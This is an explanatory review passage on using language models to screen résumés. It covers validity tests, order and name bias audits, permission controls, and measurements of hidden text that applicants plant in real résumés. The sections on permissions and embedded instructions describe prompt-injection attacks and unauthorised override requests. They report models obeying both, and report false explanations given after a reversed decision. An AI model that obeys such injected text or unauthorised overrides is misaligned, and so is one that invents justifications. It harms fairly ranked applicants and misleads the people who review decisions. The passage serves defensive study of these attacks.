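| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The results for the two Llama models show why the test needs both rules. Llama 3.3 70B scored very well on equal pairs, but it also often declined to choose when one candidate was clearly stronger. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose someone, even when the candidates were equal. A model that never chose would score 100% in the last column and zero in the others.

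For the median model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were failures to choose. Castleman and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error because a person can review the undecided cases, but that is only true if someone does. If the software must rank all 500 applicants for Rosa's job, it has to break the ties, and a better-qualified applicant could end up below where the recruiter stops by chance.

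The results also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased it by hand, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on unequal software engineering pairs fell from 96% to 69%, while its accuracy on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. The new wording apparently made the model less likely to choose one candidate over the other. Most of the other models changed less, but an employer that edits its screening prompt could cause a similar shift without noticing.

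The models did worse on real résumés. Castleman and colleagues took ten anonymised résumés of software engineers from Reddit, added any missing requirements, and made weaker and stronger versions as before. Accuracy on unequal pairs fell by an average of nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. The sample was small, but the drop suggests that synthetic résumés make screening look easier than it is.

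Some of the answers scored as correct are also open to dispute. In one example, seven of eight models did not prefer a candidate with a computer science degree over one who listed no education. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which a candidate without a degree could have.

Castleman and colleagues argue that a model with valid pairwise judgments can rank a whole pool, because it will not prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. But ranking a pool also requires consistent choices between people like Rosa and Carla, which the test does not measure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

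### The same facts in a different form

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each candidate's résumé: one with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose, and one with the kind of untidy text that extraction software can produce. A program checked that the qualifications stayed the same.

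Chen and Xiao had six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score each résumé separately. They then checked whether the comparison between two candidates changed when both résumés were put in a new form. The comparison changed in about 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but its comparisons changed in 30% of cases.

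The changes include shifts from a tie to a one-point lead as well as reversals, and some correct an earlier mistake. The rates are weak evidence about the leading models, which are far larger than those tested. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the untidy text changed the comparison most often, in 47% of cases. An extraction step could therefore affect an applicant's rank even when it preserves every fact about her.

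### Six ways to ask for a judgment

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six decision interfaces with the method of Castleman and colleagues to find out how much the choice of interface matters.

| Decision interface | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject |
| Category | Suitability from 1 to 5 |
| Score | Suitability from 0 to 100 |
| Checklist | Each qualification present, absent or unclear |
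| Pair | The stronger of two candidates, or a tie |
| List | A ranking of four candidates |

The test used 14 jobs in India from information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. Roy and colleagues selected three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add. Removing one, two or all three of the required qualifications gives seven variants, and adding one, two or all three of the preferred ones gives seven more. With the baseline, that makes 15 résumés per job and 210 in all. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times.

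Specialists in these fields checked the résumés, submitting fifteen sets of responses. They saw the edits highlighted and judged whether each edited version was stronger or weaker than the baseline. About 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended answer. The other 20% suggest that some edits made little difference to a human expert, so a model that did not react to them was not necessarily wrong.

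#### Missing qualifications

The next table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgment of the résumé fell after required qualifications were removed. For the yes-or-no interface, a fall means that the model shortlisted the résumé less often over the repeated runs.

| Model | Yes or no, one missing | Yes or no, three missing | Score, one missing | Score, three missing |
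|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Scores responded to missing requirements much more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. In 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted the candidate just as readily with three requirements missing as with none. But the test for scores is easy to pass, because even a small drop in the average score counts as a success. A model can pass it in every job and still give an unqualified applicant a high score.

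Adding preferred qualifications also had little effect on decisions in the yes-or-no interface, but this is less of a problem. If a model already shortlists the baseline résumé every time, it cannot shortlist an improved one more often.

Roy and colleagues tested four models with a checklist that asked about each requirement directly. All four reliably noticed preferred qualifications that the researchers had added to résumés. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, however, DeepSeek detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax only 26%. If an employer used MiniMax's checklist to automatically reject anyone without a required qualification, many applicants who lacked one would pass.

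Even when scores move in the right direction, they may not reflect the employer's priorities. The backend software engineer job required SQL (a database language) and automated testing, among other things. Roy and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS deducted about 20 points for missing SQL and about 4 for missing testing. DeepSeek's score rose by about 2 points without evidence of testing. The effects of the three required qualifications differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. Some of these differences may be sensible, but the employer had not asked for them.

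#### When the score moves and the decision does not

Yes-or-no answers can hide differences that scores reveal, as MiniMax's judgments of the same software engineer show. Its average score for the baseline résumé was 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications (SQL, testing and experience with web interfaces) and rose to 81.2 when it included three additional preferred qualifications. When Roy and colleagues asked for a yes or no, MiniMax shortlisted all three versions every time, so a recruiter who saw only these answers could not tell that one candidate lacked required qualifications.

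An employer could use the scores instead, but would have to choose a cutoff. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the résumés it had shortlisted from those it had rejected. The best cutoff was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

At MiniMax's cutoff of 53, all three versions of the software engineer pass, which matches the model's yes-or-no answers. At 65, the version with missing qualifications fails and the other two pass, which is probably what the employer wants. At 73, even the baseline fails, although it meets every requirement. An employer that moved from DeepSeek to MiniMax and kept its old cutoff of 73 would reject this qualified candidate.

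These cutoffs reproduce each model's own decisions, which may be bad. Nemotron's cutoff matched its yes-or-no answers best, with a balanced accuracy of 98.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shortlisted résumés that score above the cutoff and the share of rejected ones that score below it. But Nemotron's yes-or-no answers barely changed when requirements were missing, so a cutoff that reproduces them is of little use. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each type of job, in which the employer could check possible cutoffs against résumés that people have assessed carefully.

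The leading companies' models also use their scoring scales differently. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper on a résumé screening framework, reports that three OpenAI models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés. GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than the other two. A vendor that replaces one model with a newer one may therefore change who passes, even if the employer's settings stay the same.

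#### The order of the candidates

Comparing candidates directly avoids the need for a cutoff but can make the choice depend on the order of the résumés. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second in the pair. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and these two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to win when listed last, and her chances fell the earlier she appeared.

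Other tests have found a bias towards early options instead. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which is not about hiring, models showed this bias when choosing from as many as 160 options. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar results for recommendation software. An employer that wants to correct for order would therefore have to test its own model on lists of the length it uses, because later candidates do not always have an advantage.

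The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison with the candidates in different orders. For a pair, the employer can run both orders and treat the result as a tie unless the same person wins twice. Four candidates have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so for longer lists the program can only try a few random ones. Presentation order could also affect the tournaments by Yuksel and colleagues, in which a model ranks 5 to 10 applicants at a time.

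Roy and colleagues also varied the names on the résumés. They found no average difference between Indian surname groups, but Nemotron scored some groups of names common in the United States differently.

### Who may change the rules

A screening system also receives requests from people inside the company. A recruiter might ask it to explain a score, and a manager might ask it to ignore a missing certificate. Whether the system should obey depends on who is asking. A request to waive a requirement is legitimate if it comes from a senior HR administrator who has the right to waive it, but from an ordinary recruiter it is an attempt to get around the rules. A system that refused everyone would be secure but couldn't handle legitimate exceptions.

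In their second study, Roy and colleagues tested two controls. The first, role-based permissions, gives each type of user a fixed list of allowed actions. When someone logs in, the application adds their identity to the prompt, outside the text the user can write. Typing "I am the administrator" should therefore have no effect. The second control marks untrusted text by replacing its spaces with a special character. These marks run through the whole passage to signal to the model that the text comes from a user and has no authority over the rules.

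The researchers used 56 résumés, with two baselines and two weaker versions for each job. In one test, an unauthorised user asked the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. The models complied about 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule. Adding permissions cut this to about 6%, and also marking the request cut it to about 1%.

The version of the prompt that produced the 65% figure did not tell the models that users were not allowed to change the rule. The figure shows what can happen when a developer forgets to include permissions, not how often models ignore a clear prohibition.

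With both permissions and marking in place, three of the four models still carried out every authorised request. GPT-OSS also rejected every request from users who lacked permission or lied about their identity.

#### Instructions inside a résumé

Applicants have no right to change the rules, but their documents go into the prompt. Roy and colleagues placed instructions at the top, middle or end of a résumé and tested several defences. The simplest warned the model to treat the résumé as evidence and never as a source of instructions. Stronger versions added clear boundaries around the résumé, marked its text, or encoded it for the model to decode.

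Without any defence, three of the four models frequently followed the embedded instructions. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS in the test. Adding marking to the warning made MiniMax and DeepSeek much more resistant, but Nemotron still followed the instructions. Roy and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from about 96% to under 6%, which does not apply to Nemotron. An employer cannot assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

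#### Faults in the stated reasons

Roy and colleagues then checked the explanations given with the decisions in 2,191 cases where the model had originally decided against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and the stated reasons for all 93 had new faults.

Suppose the system rejects an applicant, Dev, because he lacks a required payroll certificate. A manager without the right to make exceptions then persuades it to shortlist him. If the system still lists the certificate as missing in its new explanation, a simple program could detect that the checklist contradicts the decision. But the system might instead state falsely that Dev has the certificate. The explanation would then be consistent with the decision, and a reviewer would have to check Dev's résumé to discover the error.

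The 100% rate is not surprising, because if the original decision was right under the rules, no accurate account of the résumé could justify the opposite decision. The result matters mainly because employers may rely on these explanations when they check decisions. A legitimate waiver can cause similar confusion if the record does not separate the exception from the evidence.

In 8 of the 2,098 cases (0.4%) in which an attack did not change the decision, the reasons given for it still acquired a new fault. A test that checked only decisions would miss all of these cases.

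### Why the application must enforce permissions

Even with a failure rate of 1%, a person inside the company who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who adapts their requests after each refusal could have a higher chance. Roy and colleagues did not test people who do this.

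Better prompts can lower the failure rate, but they cannot guarantee that the model will follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A programmer can mark part of a database query as data, and the database will then never run that part as a command. A language model has no such boundary. It receives the employer's rules and the applicant's résumé as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Warnings and markers make the intended boundary easier for the model to recognise, but they are part of the same text.

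The application around the model can enforce permissions. When the manager asks for an exception for Dev, the application looks up the manager's role in its own user database. If the role does not include granting waivers, the application refuses to record one or move Dev to the interview stage, whatever the model has written. The manager could still fool the model, but Dev's status would not change. Roy and colleagues likewise conclude that a prompt can inform the model about permissions, but the application has to verify identities and control important actions.

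David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online discussion between two software developers. While a model is processing an outsider's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Rosa cannot read other applicants' files or change her own status, so an agent that reads her résumé should not be able to either. The agent can pass its findings to a program whose fixed rules determine what may happen next.

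Agent teams make this rule harder to follow. The extraction agent may have no special privileges, but it can pass Rosa's words in its report to a scheduling agent that can send emails and change calendars. The restriction would therefore have to apply wherever the applicant's text goes in the pipeline.

This kind of enforcement does not stop an administrator from misusing a genuine right to make exceptions. It also does not protect the score, because the model has permission to score candidates. If hidden text in Dev's résumé raises his score from 60 to 80, the application accepts the 80 like any other score. Even if the software can only recommend, his file may then become one of the 20 that the recruiter opens.

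### Hidden text in real résumés

Controlled tests show that manipulation can work, but not how often applicants try it. The best evidence of how often they do comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that software can read but a person looking at the page cannot see. The company had removed names and contact details. One set covered July 2024 to November 2025, and the other went back to 2019.

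Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the newer set and 0.91% in the longer one. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden data, such as lists of skills or work experience, with no instruction to the model. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news article (Kingery, 2026), describes the hidden text as "instructions", which is wrong for most of these résumés.

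A warning not to follow instructions in a résumé does not protect against a hidden list of skills, because the list looks like ordinary evidence. Partly for this reason, three general-purpose detectors did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, one detector found 87 of the manipulated résumés but also flagged more than 9,000 unmanipulated ones. Another raised only five false alarms but found just seven of the manipulated résumés.

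Other companies' estimates vary. The Independent reported a figure of 1% from the hiring platform Greenhouse. The staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés scanned by its new AI system, but put the share among all its résumés in single digits. The companies may define manipulation differently.

#### How accurate is the 1% figure?

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first uses fixed rules to find text that a reader could not see, then uses GPT-5 to assess whether it looks like deliberate manipulation. The second uses GPT-5 to find differences between an image of each page and the text extracted from the file. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked a sample of the results by hand.

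| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The first detector flagged 793 résumés, 517 of which the second detector also flagged. If all 517 and 60% of the other 276 were manipulated, about 683 of the first detector's flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the second detector. Zhang and colleagues used the first detector for the full count because it was much faster and cheaper.

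At that precision, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés were not manipulated, and the remaining flagged résumés make up about 0.9% of the total. The detector may also have missed some manipulated résumés. Zhang and colleagues found none in their sample of 100 unflagged résumés and call their estimate a conservative lower bound. But finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151. The true share of manipulated résumés could therefore be a little below 1% or several times higher.

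#### The trend over time

In the set that goes back to 2019, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The newer set shows a similar decline, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase.

The number of manipulated résumés in the newer set still grew, because applications rose faster than the manipulated share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about manipulation encouraged people to try it in 2024, and that fear of detection later discouraged them. They have no direct evidence for either explanation. The early cases show that some applicants were hiding keywords before employers began using language models, presumably to influence older keyword searches.

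It is also unknown whether the hidden text helped anyone, because the data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test manipulated résumés on live systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled ranking test in which added self-praise helped most when candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage faded as more candidates used it.

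#### The risk of accusing innocent applicants

At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' test, the first detector would flag about six of the 500 applicants for Rosa's job, about one of them wrongly. Many false alarms came from decorative elements in résumé templates, leftovers from file conversion, and unusual headers or footers. The second detector sometimes labeled plainly visible text as hidden.

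An employer could choose to act only when both detectors flag a résumé. All 100 résumés in the sample that both flagged had been manipulated, so this rule would greatly reduce false accusations. But it would miss about 29% of the manipulated résumés that at least one detector found.

Even a correct flag does not prove that an applicant lied. Zhang and colleagues judged whether text was hidden and looked deliberate, but they could not check whether the applicant had the skills it listed. Someone else may also have prepared the file. Rates of hidden text differed somewhat by region, education and experience, but the researchers warn against using these differences to judge individuals. In the newer set, the rate was 1.29% in Asia and 1.01% in North America, so nearly all applicants in both regions had no hidden text.

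Employers disagree on how to treat applicants who hide text in their résumés, so two applicants who do the same thing could get opposite results. In The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a British recruiter says that some managers see it as a stroke of genius and others as deceit.

Removing the hidden text and scoring only what a person can see on the page would be fairer. This takes away any advantage without requiring the employer to decide what the applicant intended. Both detectors also identify the suspicious passage, so a recruiter can read it and ask the applicant about it before drawing any conclusion.

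## Paired-résumé audits for discrimination

A screening model can weigh qualifications correctly and still treat two equally qualified people differently because one seems to be Black, female or over 50. A paired-résumé audit tests for this by keeping the qualifications the same and changing one detail that should not matter, such as the name. If the outcomes differ systematically over many pairs, the changed detail is the likely cause.

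Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, or about 9.7% against 6.5%. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. They found a gap of 1.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use these experiments as the human baseline for an audit of language models. (Their study is separate from Gao and Jiang's comparison of one model call with two agents.)

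### How the gap is measured

Gao and colleagues measure the callback gap, which is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points. A positive gap means that White names had the higher callback rate.

A pair of résumés contributes to the gap in advancement rates between White and Black candidates only when the model advances one candidate and not the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the White candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test gives the probability of a division at least this uneven if each of those 1,396 pairs were equally likely to favor either candidate. That probability is so small that chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

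A small average gap can hide many decisions that changed when the name did. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but its gap was only 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names. These figures imply that only the Black candidate advanced in about 2,180 pairs and only the White candidate in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancel out in the average. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs.

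A gap in percentage points also means little without the underlying callback rates. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of 3.2 points gave an impact ratio of about 0.67. The same gap between callback rates of 60% and 56.8% would give a ratio of 0.95. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points found among large employers, but the larger gap does not show that the model discriminated more, because its callback rates may have been very different from the employers'.

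### What a name can stand for

Names are an imperfect signal of race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that names also suggest social class and how foreign someone is, so an audit can't attribute a gap to race alone. A model may also fail to pick up the signal, in which case the audit would find no gap even if the model would discriminate against an applicant who stated her race.

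Models can also prefer particular names for no obvious reason. *Fragile preferences*, a paper on the effects of order, reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%), although the researchers had picked names without cues to race or ethnicity. In an audit with only a few names per group, such a preference could be mistaken for discrimination.

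Averages over many names can hide large differences in individual cases. Roy and colleagues found no average difference between Indian surname groups, but DeepSeek scored the same orthopaedic surgeon 30 under the name "Rahul Damor" and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". One extreme case among thousands does not establish a pattern, but a gap that large would matter a great deal to the applicant.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

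Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no, without explanation, on whether to offer a phone interview. They tested 14 models for racial bias and 13 for gender bias. The gender tests used 48,048 pairs per model. The table gives the results for six of the models.

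| Model | Race: group favoured, in points | Gender: group favoured, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and only it clearly favoured men. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear racial gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

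Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations. They suggest that later training first pushed models past neutrality into favouring minority-coded names, then brought them closer to neutral as the techniques improved. They did not test this explanation, and their comparison includes only one model from the earlier generation.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models that are now several generations old, including LLaMA 2, Mistral and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, although most models recommended slightly lower pay for women. Some models from GPT-3.5-turbo's period therefore already favoured women in hiring.

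Models released around the same time can also differ as much as models from different periods. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model released a few months later, had no clear racial gap. An employer therefore cannot predict the direction of a model's bias from its release date.

### Other audits, other answers

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, reports very small effects of race and gender. The audit also checked that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality, since a model that ignored the résumé would also show no bias. Further tests used weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit to try to provoke discrimination. The effects stayed small, although the one open-weight model responded to some explicit signals of minority status.

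*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that language models favoured women when choosing between candidates. Each of 22 models received a job description and two synthetic CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and picked the better candidate. It then judged the same pair again with the names swapped. Over 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in all 22. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The gap disappeared when the names were replaced with neutral labels assigned equally often to men and women.

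The models still showed some sensitivity to stereotypes. They favoured women more strongly in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48.

Other audits disagree about which groups the models favour. eWeek reports that Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi tested mid-sized open-source models on 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and found that most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit that changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and people of colour higher than White men.

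#### Forced choices

Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. When Rozado asked the same models to rate each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. Suppose a model would give Rosa 80.1 points out of 100 and an equally qualified man 80.0. The difference is trivial in a list of scores, but if the model must choose one of them and follows those scores, it will choose Rosa every time.

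Forcing a model to choose between two résumés can turn a very weak preference into a large gap in selection rates. Such a gap can also arise in real hiring, because an employer that ranks its applicants has to separate near-equals. Castleman and colleagues found that models selected equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups at different rates, even when the models were free to decline to choose.

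Asking a model yes-or-no questions about candidates can hide bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of résumés without identifying details, most models shortlisted every candidate. When everyone passes, all groups have the same selection rate, so the audit cannot detect bias in how the model evaluates them.

#### Does the format explain the disagreement?

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated them from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed.

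The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily produce, and the average shortlisting rate was 56%.

A null result is convincing only if the test could have found a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Hiring ratings were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. The audit makes a large average bias in these five models unlikely, but does not rule out small gaps like many of those Gao and colleagues found with far more résumés.

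When the models could rank candidates as tied, they tied four copies of one application under names from four racial groups every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models took special care about race. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models may have tied the candidates because the applications were otherwise identical, because they recognised a test, or both.

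To avoid this problem, the researchers also had the models rank applicants of varying quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each quality level and list position. This time the models did not give applicants tied ranks. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear.

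Order mattered much more in Rozado's forced choices, where the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. This did not create the gender gap, because men and women came first equally often. A real employer may not balance the order. Listing applicants alphabetically, for example, could give a lasting advantage to people whose surnames start with A, and surnames vary between ethnic groups.

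#### Errors in the audits themselves

A mistake in building the résumés can look like discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points because the sample had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. *Minimal But Conditional* reports that most of the models' preference for candidates who seemed more experienced also came from how the researchers had constructed the résumés.

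The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used language about cultural fit. That experiment gave the models explicit demographic labels, which real résumés seldom contain. This difference may be why cultural-fit language had so little effect in *Minimal But Conditional*. Two employers could still get different results from the same model because their advertisements differ.

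### Bias that travels in a summary

Most audits measure a score or a decision. In an agent team, one model often writes a summary that another model reads, and the candidate's name can influence its wording. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues studied this step in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), using nearly a million summaries.

One audit used 1,073 synthetic résumés for 232 job titles, paired with real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, each signalling a man or a woman from one of four racial or ethnic groups. Four models then wrote four-sentence summaries. The first three sentences stated facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the person suited the job. The models had to leave out names and gendered pronouns, and nearly always did.

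The factual sentences changed little with the name, and the average tone was almost the same for every group. The differences appeared in the fourth sentence, mainly in a minority of extreme cases and mostly with the three open-weight models. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama described a capacity ("the ability to direct staff") under an Asian woman's name but experience ("staff management, organizational development") under a Black man's.

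A name can affect a decision even if the model making the decision never receives the name. Suppose a summariser reads Rosa's named file and writes that she "could support a payroll team". With a different name on the same file, it might have written that she "runs payroll". The software then deletes her name and passes the summary to a scoring agent. The weaker wording lowers Rosa's score, but an audit that changed names only at the scoring step would miss the effect, because the summary no longer contains a name. To prevent this, the software has to remove the name before the first model reads the file.

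Nghiem and colleagues tested the effect by having two models score candidates from 1 to 10 based on the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone, or the full summary. Gemma wrote the summaries in this test. The table shows how often a résumé's score varied by at least two points across the eight names.

| Material scored | GPT-4o-mini as scorer | Gemma as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
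| Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Large score differences were about two and a half times as common with the evaluative sentence alone as with the résumé. Scores from the full summary were nearly as stable on average as scores from the résumé, so the facts in the other three sentences seem to limit these differences. But among the tenth of cases where the evaluative wording varied most, 15.2% of full-summary scores differed by at least two points, compared with 7.2% of résumé scores.

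The researchers also measured how often changing the name would reverse a decision. For each résumé, they calculated the share of the 28 possible pairs of the eight names that gave opposite results. A résumé that passes under six names and fails under two has 12 such pairs, or 43%. With a pass mark of 6, this share averaged 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.2% for Gemma when the models read only the evaluative sentence, and 4.4% for both when they read the full summary.

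The scores based on the evaluative sentence showed almost no average difference between groups. One candidate scored higher under a Black woman's name and another scored lower, so an impact ratio would have looked acceptable. Scoring the résumés directly did show a consistent racial bias, so an employer could introduce summaries, see the group gap disappear and not notice that decisions about individuals had become less stable.

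Much of this instability occurs even without a name change. In 72% to 88% of the extreme cases, the wording also varied unusually widely when the model summarised the same résumé twice under the same name. Changing the name mostly increases variation in summaries that were already unstable. As an inexpensive safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues recommend running the summariser twice and sending the candidate to a person if the two assessments differ widely.

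An earlier audit, *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025), also found that summaries depended on race. They differed meaningfully between racial groups in nearly 10% of cases and between genders in 1%.

*Beyond the Name* reports that models could often infer ethnicity from résumés with the names deleted, even when all candidates declared the same languages. The inference had no detectable effect on screening. Any common difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

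### Age and disability

Age is hard to infer from a name, so auditors usually vary the graduation year instead. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used this method to test ten open-weight models on jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview. One candidate appeared in eight versions that combined Black or White names, men's or women's names, and a graduation year that implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The researchers balanced the order of the candidates over 20 runs.

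All ten models chose the older applicant's version of a résumé less often than the younger applicant's, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Most models leaned towards Black and female candidates. A model could therefore pass an audit limited to race and gender while disadvantaging older applicants.

Bone and colleagues also tested the base version of each model, before it was trained to follow instructions. This post-training lowered older candidates' chances by an average of 3.6 points, with a drop in eight of the ten models. After it, the models also gave more weight to job titles, skills and degrees. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could examine intermediate versions, and the same stage of training produced both the larger age bias and the greatest improvement in judging qualifications.

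Age is hard to separate from experience. If only the graduation date changes, the older candidate has the same listed jobs and skills as the younger one despite having had 20 more years to acquire them. A model might treat this as a sign of slow progress. Giving the older candidate a longer career would instead make them better qualified than the younger one. The apparent preference for experienced candidates in *Minimal But Conditional* shows how easily age and experience can be confused.

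Disability has received much less attention. An auditor cannot signal it with a name, so has to add something to the résumé, such as an award from a disability organisation or an explanation for a career break. That line may also look like an achievement or a gap, so a fair comparison needs a similar line unrelated to disability in the other résumé. According to a University of Washington news article (2024), earlier studies found disability bias in ChatGPT but were relatively small, with only one résumé or four job listings.

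Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, report a far broader study, covering 29 models and 177 occupations. They conclude that alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want, increases the influence of race, gender and disability on hiring decisions. This and the results on age give reason to doubt that such training makes a model neutral. Even a large résumé test leaves out other barriers that disabled applicants face, such as an interview agent that misinterprets their speech.

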